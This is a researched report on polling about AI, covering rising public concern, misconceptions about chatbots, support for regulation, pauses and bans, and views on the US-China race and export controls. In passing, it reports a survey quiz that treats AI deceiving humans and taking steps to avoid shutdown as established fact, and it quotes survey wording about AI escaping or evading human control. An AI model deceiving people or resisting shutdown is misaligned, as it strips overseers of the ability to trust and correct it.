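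| Year | Heard or read a lot about AI | Have used ChatGPT | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | 26% | – | 38% | 15% |
| 2023 | 33% | 18% | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 40% | 23% | 51% | 11% |
| 2025 | 47% | 34% | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 48% | 44% | 52% | 9% |

Pew changed the wording of some questions. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition. In 2026 it dropped an introduction to the awareness question and asked about ChatGPT alongside other chatbots. These changes do not affect the most important comparison, the rise in concern from 38 to 52 percent between 2022 and 2023.

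Pew ran its 2022 survey in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and its next one in the summer of 2023. Concern rose between the two surveys, but people's own use of the chatbot can't explain much of the rise. Only 18 percent had tried it by 2023, so nearly four in five users would have had to become concerned to account for the whole increase. Most of the people who became concerned were probably reacting to news and conversation. During those months, prominent researchers publicly warned that AI might threaten humanity.

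After 2023, the share of people who had used ChatGPT more than doubled and the share who had heard a lot about AI rose by 15 points, but the overall level of concern hardly changed. Pew draws its samples from a standing panel, so some of the same people will have answered in more than one year, but the published totals don't show how many of them changed their answers.

Other series show more change. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten Americans told Gallup in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier, after two years of improving attitudes. Since 2020, Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, has asked people to choose between a statement about AI's risks and one about its benefits. Its *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* also reports growing worry, based on this question.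 The risk statement lists job loss, loss of privacy and abuse of data, while the benefit statement gives no examples. This imbalance probably overstates people's worry, but it can't explain why more of them choose the risk statement now than in 2020.

Use may not be rising steadily either. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who use AI every day in their personal lives grew from 14 percent in April 2025 to 21 percent that November, and the share who never use it fell from 51 to 38 percent. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that the share who said they used AI almost every day fell from 22 percent in February and March 2026 to 16 percent in June and July. School and work holidays may account for some of the drop, though daily use also fell among people over 65.

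### The same decisions, before and after ChatGPT

A Swiss study asked about particular decisions instead of AI in general. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both times they asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing an illness, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a medical treatment and releasing a prisoner. These are the answers averaged over all seven:

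| Answer | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not acceptable at all | 24% | 30% |
| Rather unacceptable | 23% | 22% |
| Neutral | 15% | 16% |
| Rather acceptable | 23% | 21% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13% | 10% |
| Don't know | 2% | 1% |

The share of people giving either of the two negative answers rose from 47 to 52 percent, so a small majority came to reject AI decisions, and more firmly than before. The share who wanted only a human to decide, with no help from AI, grew from 18 to 26 percent. Most people still preferred some combination of human and AI. Acceptance fell by a statistically significant amount in four or five of the seven cases (the paper gives both counts).

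None of the seven decisions involved a chatbot. Baumann and colleagues also told people to think of existing systems such as Alexa, self-driving cars and facial recognition, and to ignore the intelligent machines of films. People therefore became warier of AI in loans and medicine during the period when chatbots, a different kind of AI, became famous. News coverage may explain the connection, since the share of Swiss news that mentioned AI tripled, but in the study only the timing links the change to ChatGPT.

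The paper calls its surveys "waves" but analyzes them as two separate samples, so it can't show how many individuals changed their minds. It does show that acceptance held fairly steady among people with university degrees and fell among those with less education.

### What people think a chatbot is doing

A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, using patterns it learned from enormous amounts of writing. In a 2025 poll for the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-leaning think tank, about 45 percent of Americans thought ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database. About 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten replies, so at most about a third could have chosen the right answer.

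The first mistake is understandable because many chatbots now search the web before they reply. Gottfried and colleagues found that looking for information is the most common use, reported by 42 percent of adults. A person who sees a chatbot cite a web page could think that it has looked the answer up, even though it still composes the reply by prediction.

These shares don't show whether the mistakes affect what people want from the law. Someone who believes that a company wrote every reply in advance can blame the company for a bad one but has no reason to fear that the system will do something its makers never intended. If she learned that nobody had written the replies, she might well want stricter rules. A split-ballot experiment could test this by explaining text prediction to a random half of the sample.

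Whether AI systems have experiences is harder to score as right or wrong, because scientists have no agreed test. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that some AI system could feel or perceive anything. These are the median answers:

| | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
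| Such a system exists now | 5% | 1% |
| One will exist by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| One will exist by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| None ever will | 25% | 10% |

The public's average answer for "now" was 16 percent, well above the median, so a minority must have thought it quite likely. Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, had concluded from earlier surveys that the public, unlike researchers, tends to think of AI as humanlike. The two groups differ more clearly on which tasks require experience. Most of the public thought an AI system would need it to work as a therapist or a judge or to write complex books, but there was no ability on the list that most researchers thought required it. People who hold the public's view may start to believe that AI has feelings when they see it do such work well.

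People's forecasts about AI having experiences don't seem to explain whether they want to regulate it. The public's and the researchers' overall forecasts did not differ significantly, but 66 percent of the public wanted governments to immediately regulate AI systems with experiences, compared with 41 percent of the researchers. The public was divided over a ban, with 31 percent in favor and 41 percent against.

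### Fear of losing control

*Understanding support for AI regulation*, a German study by Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), examined how beliefs about AI relate to one another. It used telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over, which the polling firm Forsa had conducted for the German government on June 26–28, 2023. About 70 percent feared that AI would become uncontrollable, and 90 percent thought it should be subject to legal requirements.

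They fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect answers that help to predict one another. If the only path from one answer to another runs through a third, the first doesn't help to predict the second once the third is known. In this network, an arrow runs from fear that AI will become uncontrollable to opinions on whether the planned European Union rules were strict enough, and another runs from those opinions to support for having legal requirements at all.

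| How far people agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable | Thought the EU rules not strict enough |
|---|---|
| Strongly disagreed | 17% |
| Somewhat disagreed | 14% |
| Somewhat agreed | 28% |
| Strongly agreed | 48% |

Fear made much less difference to whether people wanted any rules. The paper's tables, taken together, suggest that about 91 percent of the most fearful people and 88 percent of the least fearful wanted legal requirements. Support for them was 93 percent among people who thought the EU rules too weak, 92 percent among those who thought them about right, and 73 percent even among those who thought them too strict. Because nearly everyone was in favor, no belief could have separated supporters from opponents very well.

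Cremaschi and colleagues report that fear of losing control accounts for 87.7 percent of the variance in opinions on the EU rules. They define the measure like this:

share explained = variance of the group averages / variance of all the answers

Applying this formula to the table above gives only about 9 percent for the answer "not strict enough". The published number is probably a share of the variation that the network could predict, which is a small part of the total variation. Fear was still the best predictor of these opinions, but many fearful people were satisfied with the rules.

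Some of the answers may also have been nonattitudes, given by people who had no real opinion. Only 23 percent had heard of the EU regulation, yet 92 percent gave an opinion on how strict it was, so at least two-thirds of the sample judged a law that was new to them. People who feel uneasy about AI might say "not strict enough" about almost any law. The arrows don't establish causes either, because everyone was interviewed only once and the researchers had ruled out some directions of influence in advance.

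The strongest predictor of whether people saw AI as a risk or an opportunity was whether they thought it would make everyday life easier. Among those who strongly agreed that it would, 68 percent called AI an opportunity and 15 percent a risk. Among those who strongly disagreed, 15 percent called it an opportunity and 66 percent a risk.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in the United States, 38 percent of respondents said they were very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 35 percent said they were somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that 73 percent believe there is such a risk. That is probably right, but the answers give little indication of how large they think the risk is, because a person can be somewhat concerned about a potential threat they think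 is very unlikely.

### Users who worry, and fears about jobs

The evidence is mixed on whether using AI reassures people. In Germany, people who were very interested in AI saw it more favorably. In the United States, younger adults use AI more but are also more worried about it. Among adults under 50, 57 percent use ChatGPT, compared with 28 percent of older adults. Yet in February 2026, 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over. Park (2026) reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that young adults' concern has been rising.

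Many people seem to judge the chatbots they use separately from AI as a whole. Three in ten adults, or about 60 percent of users, say that chatbots help their productivity, while 5 percent of adults say that they hurt it. Thirty-one percent expect AI to be bad for them personally over the next 20 years, and 40 percent expect it to be bad for society. Someone who writes reports faster with a chatbot can still worry that her employer will need fewer people to write them.

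Worry about jobs has grown while general concern has stayed level. In surveys by Quinnipiac University (2026), the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Gallup found that the share who expected fewer jobs within ten years rose less, from 73 to 79 percent over about a year. Among people aged 18 to 29, that share rose from 62 to 75 percent. Pew's measure of concern rose by only 2 points in the same period, a change that could be due to chance. People who were already "more concerned than excited" could not give a stronger answer, so Pew's question may have missed some of the new worry.

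Fewer people worry about their own jobs. In a survey from February and March 2026, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 41 percent of people with jobs were at least somewhat worried that they would lose work or hours because of AI.

Distrust of AI companies is common, but it has not risen overall. In both 2024 and 2026, 59 percent of respondents to Pew's surveys lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In May 2026, large majorities said that companies encourage people to use AI because they want more power for themselves and want to replace human workers, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. Smaller majorities also said that companies want to advance science and medicine or make tasks easier.

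Polls do not clearly show whether news about AI's dangers has changed opinion. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, write that the risk of AI escaping human control has become a more pressing concern, and that even the heads of leading AI companies have called for a slowdown. In February 2026, 63 percent told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 64 percent said that it was developing too fast, 27 percent that the pace was about right and 8 percent that it was too slow. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 percent did, so the two polls are not a strict before-and-after comparison, but they give no sign of a jump like the one after Chernobyl. Most people already thought AI was moving too fast by February, which left fewer people for further warnings to persuade.

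### How the parties changed places

The unchanged 59 percent who distrusted AI companies hid movement in both parties. These are the shares with little or no confidence, from Gottfried and colleagues, who count independents with the party they lean toward:

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Everyone | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
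| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, and people tend to trust a government more when their own party runs it. Confidence in the companies also split by party, although the companies were mostly the same in both surveys. Several of their leaders had grown closer to Trump by the second survey, which may have made the companies look like his allies.

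The parties also differ over the pace of development. In the September AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About four months earlier, YouGov had found a much smaller gap, with 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans saying that AI was advancing too quickly. Trump has since argued against slowing down, and Republicans may have taken their cue from him. But YouGov uses an opt-in panel and AP-NORC a random sample, so some of the change may come from comparing two pollsters. YouGov also found a wide gap in September on a different question, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*).

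AI still divides the parties less than most issues do. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled various issues better than he had. On regulating AI, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have. This 65-point gap was large, but it was the smallest of any issue in the survey. Because the question named two politicians, people could answer it out of party loyalty without knowing anything about AI policy.

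### Five surveys and many countries

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 that used random samples but asked different questions, and more people were negative than positive in every one. The size of the positive group depended heavily on the answer options. In Pew's survey, only 9 percent chose the positive answer, while 37 percent took a middle option. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 34 percent thought AI would do more good than harm and 55 percent thought it would do more harm than good. An AI company and its critics could therefore cite positive shares that differ almost fourfold, though neither share is a majority.

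Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about it in 34 of 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). A week earlier, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported that a separate Pew survey, also of 37 countries, found pessimism about jobs and inequality. The results are compatible, since a person can like using AI and still expect it to eliminate jobs.

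Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". This doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid, because rich countries also have more office jobs that AI might replace, and their people may have less to gain from further growth. Within those countries, users could even be less worried than non-users.

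### How much the issue matters to people

About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This is weak evidence that the issue was a priority for them, because they could call every goal on the list important without choosing between them. Asking people to name the country's most important problem is a stricter test, and few named the atomic bomb when asked in October 1945.

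By the autumn of 2026, AI had not become a clear reason to choose one party over the other. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. But Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centers featured prominently in major races before the midterm elections. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey earlier that year, 49 percent opposed new data centers in their area (31 percent strongly) and 21 percent favored them. Only 14 percent expected AI to have a good effect on household utility costs, so some of this opposition is probably about electricity bills rather than what AI systems might do.

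## Who the public wants to control artificial intelligence

People who worry about AI might want Congress, an international body or the companies themselves to make the rules, or might want nobody to build more powerful systems. Pollsters have asked about all of these options, and the answers depend heavily on which ones each question offers.

### Safety before innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to test which kinds of rules people prefer. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random on three features:

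| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules would strengthen | "people's safety against AI harms" | "technological innovation in AI" |
| Who would develop them | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where they would apply | International level | National level |

People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. Making the rules international and having governments develop them each added 2.9 points.

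These averages understate the preference for safety. In about three of every seven pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. For the overall gap to be 12.5 points, about 61 percent must have chosen safety in the other four. By the same calculation, respondents preferred international rules to national ones by only about 53 percent to 47.

The countries differed a good deal. These are the effects in percentage points:

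| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| China | +1.3 | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| India | +3.0 | +1.6 | +5.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0 | +7.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 |

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that people in all seven countries put safety first, but the preference in China and India was small enough that it could be due to chance.

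The American figure for international rules has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so the average effect really was close to zero. That could mean Americans don't care whether the rules are international, or that those who want international rules balance those who don't. A Fox News (2026) poll of registered voters suggests the second explanation. In May 2026, 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and six in ten Republicans favored acting alone.

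People in China preferred national rules. They also had the strongest preference for government control, so they may have trusted their own government most. But in a survey described by the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese students leaned toward the view that safe AI requires cooperation with the United States. These findings are compatible, because a person can want two governments to cooperate while each writes its own laws.

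The experiment has some weaknesses. The safety option mentioned people and harms, while the innovation option named no benefit, although everyone had first read about possible benefits and risks in each area. About 39 percent failed a difficult attention check, but the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed. The survey described international rules only as rules that many countries agree on, without naming the countries or mentioning enforcement, so people may have pictured something quite different from a treaty that binds the United States and China.

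### A pause alone, and a pause with an alternative

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* reported in October 2025 that 64 percent of Americans supported an "immediate pause" on developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, and in 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

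The same survey found that 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. People rated each approach separately, so at least 37 percent must have supported both a pause and slow development. They may have wanted first one and then the other, but the survey can't show which they would choose if they had to pick one.

Another question did ask people to choose, this time about "superhuman AI", meaning systems far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Again 64 percent were against going ahead as things stand: 30 percent thought nobody should ever develop it, and about 34 percent would wait until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible.

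The survey's 2,000 respondents had read descriptions of the technology, which appear in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full results published by the polling firm Bryson Gillette. The description of superhuman AI mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. It also said that, according to many researchers, superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI "within months or even weeks", which may have made a pause seem more urgent. If the interviews followed the order of the published results, people had also rated a dozen risks, including human extinction, and a similar number of benefits before giving their views on policy. The survey therefore measured the opinions of people who had just spent several minutes thinking about advanced AI, which most of the public has not done.

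The AI Policy Institute took a different approach in June 2026, when it made people choose between two policies at a time. The institute calls its research independent, but it also promotes government rules against extreme risks from AI. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording that 1,007 likely voters saw:

| Option | What it would do |
|---|---|
| No regulation | "All responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users of AI models" |
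| Required standards | Companies would have to meet safety and security standards, with guardrails to stop their most advanced models from helping to make biological weapons or "evading human control" |
| Temporary ban | Building systems more powerful than today's "would be made illegal for the time being", until research proved them safe |

These were the results:

| Choice | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | Not sure |
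|---|---|---|---|
| Required standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Required standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

Sixty-three percent of voters preferred a ban to no regulation, but only 21 percent preferred it to required standards, so a campaigner for a ban and an opponent could each truthfully cite a figure that supports their side. At least 42 percent must have chosen the ban over no regulation but not over required standards. Those answers are consistent for someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least.

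Support for banning local data centers also varied with the alternative offered, even though the wording of the ban was identical. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57 percent would ban them if the alternative was data centers with no special rules for AI, but only 38 percent would if the alternative came with guardrails and protections for workers.

Forced-choice questions can also mislead. The required-standards option included guardrails that keep AI under human control, but many supporters of regulation argue that nobody yet knows how to do that, as the institute's report notes. A voter who found this argument convincing might well have preferred the ban. In the sameField, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can show that they can control them, which is close to a conditional ban. At least 48 percent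 must have both agreed with that statement and chosen standards over the ban. Some may have agreed because survey respondents tend to agree with statements. Others may have seen a real difference between the statement and the ban, since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans.

"No regulation" was also less popular than lighter forms of oversight, which attracted about three times as many people but still lost by wide margins. When the choice was between required government review and voluntary review, 65 percent chose required review and 22 percent chose voluntary review. When the choice was between standards led by the government and standards led by companies, 24 percent chose the companies. These lighter alternatives are closer to what many opponents of regulation propose.

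The institute has found much the same in other polls. In the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, voters chose among four approaches, from pausing the technology to letting companies develop it freely, and 80 percent picked mandatory safety measures. People who are unsure often choose a moderate-sounding option, so the list of options may have inflated this majority. But required standards also won when voters chose between just two options, with no middle one available.

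Support is highest when a question presents a single proposal without an alternative. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before companies deploy them, and 80 percent supported letting the federal government block a risky system. The 9-point difference suggests somewhat more support for reviewing systems than for the power to act on the results.

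### Whom people would put in charge

Americans want somebody other than the developer to check AI systems, but they don't agree on who should write the rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72 percent said independent experts should test AI systems for safety, 48 percent said the government should, and 37 percent said each company should. Asked who should make the rules, 54 percent chose the federal government and 53 percent chose companies working together. People could evidently choose more than one answer, so many may have wanted both.

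In the Fox News poll, 54 percent said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, slightly more than the 51 percent who said so of the federal government. "Responsibility" can mean a duty as well as a power, and since most Americans distrust AI companies, some people may have meant that the companies should have to fix the problems they cause.

The Future of Life Institute asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organizations came first, closely followed by national government agencies, and AI companies came fourth. Most people can't picture an "international scientific organization" as they can the United Nations, and the name suggests expertise without politics. The result may reflect trust in scientists more than willingness to give up national control.

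In March and April 2025, RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the American government, asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that the most popular answer was "none of the above". Among people who picked one of the actual options, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

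People who chose "none of the above" could have had no opinion, as Sargent and colleagues assume, but they could just as well have firmly believed that nobody on the list deserved trust. The question didn't distinguish between the two. The evidence on who favored a multinational partnership is stronger. Each extra point people gave to the importance of monitoring AI, on a scale from 0 to 10, raised their odds of choosing that partnership over "none of the above" by about 23 percent. Worry about Chinese leadership in AI made no clear difference to that choice, but it raised the odds of choosing the American government.

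People who know more about AI also seem to want stricter control, the opposite of what the deficit model would predict. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 79 percent of people who scored high on a quiz about what AI can do thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of low scorers. Thirty-nine percent of low scorers supported unrestricted development.

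The quiz itself probably produced some of this pattern. To get full marks, people had to know that AI can already deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down, so those who had read alarming news about AI would score better. Low scorers were also less likely to accept most arguments for AI, such as curing diseases, so many may have been unsure about everything. Self-rated knowledge, a simpler measure, gives the reverse result. Among people who described their knowledge as advanced or expert, 46 percent supported unrestricted development. Some of them work in the industry, and others may be overconfident, like some opponents of GM food.

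### Most Americans don't think their country is ahead

American politicians often argue that strict rules would hand the lead in AI to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this argument a powerful political tool and quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to win was to out-innovate China, not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

The argument assumes that the United States has a lead to lose, and few Americans think it does. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults which country was more advanced in developing AI:

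| Answer | Everyone | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36% | 30% | 43% |
| The United States | 12% | 17% | 9% |
| Both about equally | 18% | 20% | 16% |
| Not sure | 33% | 33% | 32% |

The 12 percent were right if the measure is the best models, since those of American companies were some months ahead of the best Chinese ones. But Pew asked about "developing" AI in general. Someone thinking of factory robots, new power stations or freely downloadable models, the best of which are Chinese, would have better reasons to say China.

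People who use chatbots were as likely as others to say, mistakenly, that China leads (36 percent of both groups), though they were somewhat more likely to say that the United States does (16 percent against 9).

Americans had a similar impression well before the current Chinese models appeared. In the 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe, one random group rated American AI research and another rated China's. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that 46 percent of the first group rated American research above average or the best in the world, while 52 percent of the second group gave Chinese research those ratings. At the time, the United States had 42 percent of the world's AI companies and China had 23 percent. Americans had also overestimated a rival in 1947, when most thought Russia was already making atomic bombs.

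People outside the United States hold this belief too. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) describes a poll by the British firm Public First in which people in much of the world saw China as the leading power in AI.

It is unclear whether this belief affects what Americans want from policy. If thinking that China is ahead made people want to race, Democrats should care more than Republicans about American leadership. But in the same Pew survey, 34 percent of Democrats called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. These figures compare parties, and the pattern could differ among individuals within each party. A split-ballot experiment could test the belief's effect by telling a random half of the sample how American and Chinese models compare, then asking everyone about regulation.

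### Choosing between the lead and the rules

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, although the size of the majority depends on the answer options. Pew found that 43 percent called U.S. leadership extremely or very important and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10.

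When pollsters ask people to choose between this goal and safety, most choose safety. In the Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works to strengthen the United States in technological competition with China, so it had little reason to want this result. But the question used the word *maintaining*, which implied that good rules already existed, and it offered a choice between rules and speed without mentioning a rival.

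Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports on an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, a firm that polls mainly for Democratic and progressive groups. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might give up its lead to China. More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it, even with that trade-off. In an earlier survey by the firm, a majority had also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down.

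These voters accepted only a possible loss, and the question didn't describe what losing would mean. In a real campaign, opponents would talk about Chinese weapons and cyberattacks, and support for stricter rules might fall. Many voters also think China is already ahead, and they might accept stricter rules more easily because they don't believe there is a lead to lose. No poll has compared their answers with everyone else's.

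Questions about working with other countries give a less comfortable majority:

| Survey | Choice | For working with others | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Develop AI with a broad group of allies (42%), with the closest allies (19%), or alone | 61% | 14% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Support or oppose shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 26% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Coordinate regulation with other countries, or act independently | 51% | 49% |

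The results vary much less than they did for international control of the atom in the autumn of 1945, but the majority shrinks as the partners become less clearly friendly. Gallup mentioned only allies and friendly countries. The AI Policy Institute compared the standards to agreements on aviation safety and mentioned allies, but it also included the objection that China would keep developing AI without restrictions. Fox named no partners and offered an attractive alternative, since "independently" sounds like strength.

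None of these questions proposed China as a partner. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey did, in an experiment on whether arguments about an arms race change people's minds. Everyone first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Random groups then read one of three short news articles, or none:

- A national security official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
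- Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and appealed to common humanity.

The survey then asked whether people agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even at the risk of a worse arms race. It also asked whether the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05.

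Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent, according to GovAI. None of the articles noticeably raised support for cooperation. Strangely, Hawking's version of the same warning had no clear effect. With three articles and two questions, there were six chances to find an effect, so one might have appeared by luck. The comparison group had also read about an arms race, which may have already given them most of the message. The results are eight years old, and someone should repeat the experiment now that people have used AI and heard more about the competition with China.

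### Models, chips and safety research

In 1945 the question of who should control the atomic bomb became one of whether to share its secret. The nearest equivalents for AI are the specialized chips used to train models and a model's *weights*, the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. A company can't take the weights back once it has published them.

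Most Americans support restricting exports of AI to rival nations. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked about "export controls and restrictions" on sharing AI software and hardware with "China, Russia, and other adversary nations". After hearing that the controls would protect national security but might hurt American companies and push other countries to build their own industries, 64 percent supported them and 16 percent opposed them. In an earlier poll by the institute, reported by TIME, 63 percent wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14 percent disagreed. Because the questions differed, the similar results are only weak evidence that opinion has stayed stable.

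Like Gallup's question about the atomic secret, both questions describe a transfer with nothing in return. Calling the recipient an "adversary" also assumes part of the answer. The 2026 question combined software with hardware, but a person could reasonably support selling chips to China, since the United States could stop the sales later, and still oppose handing over models.

Support for secrecy extends to protecting models from theft. Seventy percent wanted the government to require companies to protect powerful systems from foreign governments, and 14 percent were opposed. When the institute asked which goal should come first, 71 percent chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's advantage, while 17 percent chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Many people therefore seem to see control over companies and secrecy toward rivals as parts of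 the same caution, though Congress often treats them as separate causes.

Pollsters seem not to have asked a good question about publishing model weights. Such a question would have to explain what weights are and give both sides of the argument. Publication lets universities, small companies and poorer countries use and study a model without depending on its maker, but it gives criminals and hostile governments the same access. Support for export controls doesn't show that people oppose publication, because someone who opposes selling a model to China may not realize that publishing it would let China have it for free.

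There is also little evidence on whether the public wants allies to have access to American AI. Gallup asked about developing AI *with* allies, and people who support joint development might still object to giving them a finished American model. To find out, a survey would have to ask separately about chips, models and research, and name the countries.

The surveys leave open whether Americans would support sharing AI safety research with China. If an American laboratory found a reliable way to keep an AI system under human control, Americans might be safer if Chinese laboratories used it too. Sharing it would be closer to explaining how to prevent a reactor accident than to explaining how to build a bomb. People weakly agreed with the 2018 statement on cooperation, which mentioned joint work between American and Chinese laboratories and common safety standards. But the statement also mentioned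 giving up American advantages, so the responses don't show how people would react to sharing safety methods alone.

### Discussion, inspectors and cheating

Most of these answers came from people who had thought about the subject for a minute or two. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults arguments on both sides before asking for their conclusions. Many were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favored five proposals then before Congress to regulate AI. Majorities of both parties also favored an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

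This is better evidence of considered opinion than an ordinary poll. But the reported figures are people's final views, so they don't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. Participants also read the arguments alone, without discussing them.

Deliberative polls measure the opinions of a random sample of people before and after they discuss a subject with access to experts. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on AI in October 2023, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It covered how chatbots should behave, not who should control the technology. No deliberative poll or citizens' assembly seems to have measured views on an AI ban or an international AI agency before and after discussion.

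The closest thing to a survey about an AI treaty is a conjoint experiment run from June to August 2024 in Britain, China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, presents early results from 45,135 people. Respondents judged proposed global agreements that differed in how many countries joined, who led the drafting, which risks were covered and who enforced the rules. They favored broad membership, leadership by the United Nations and some form of enforcement.

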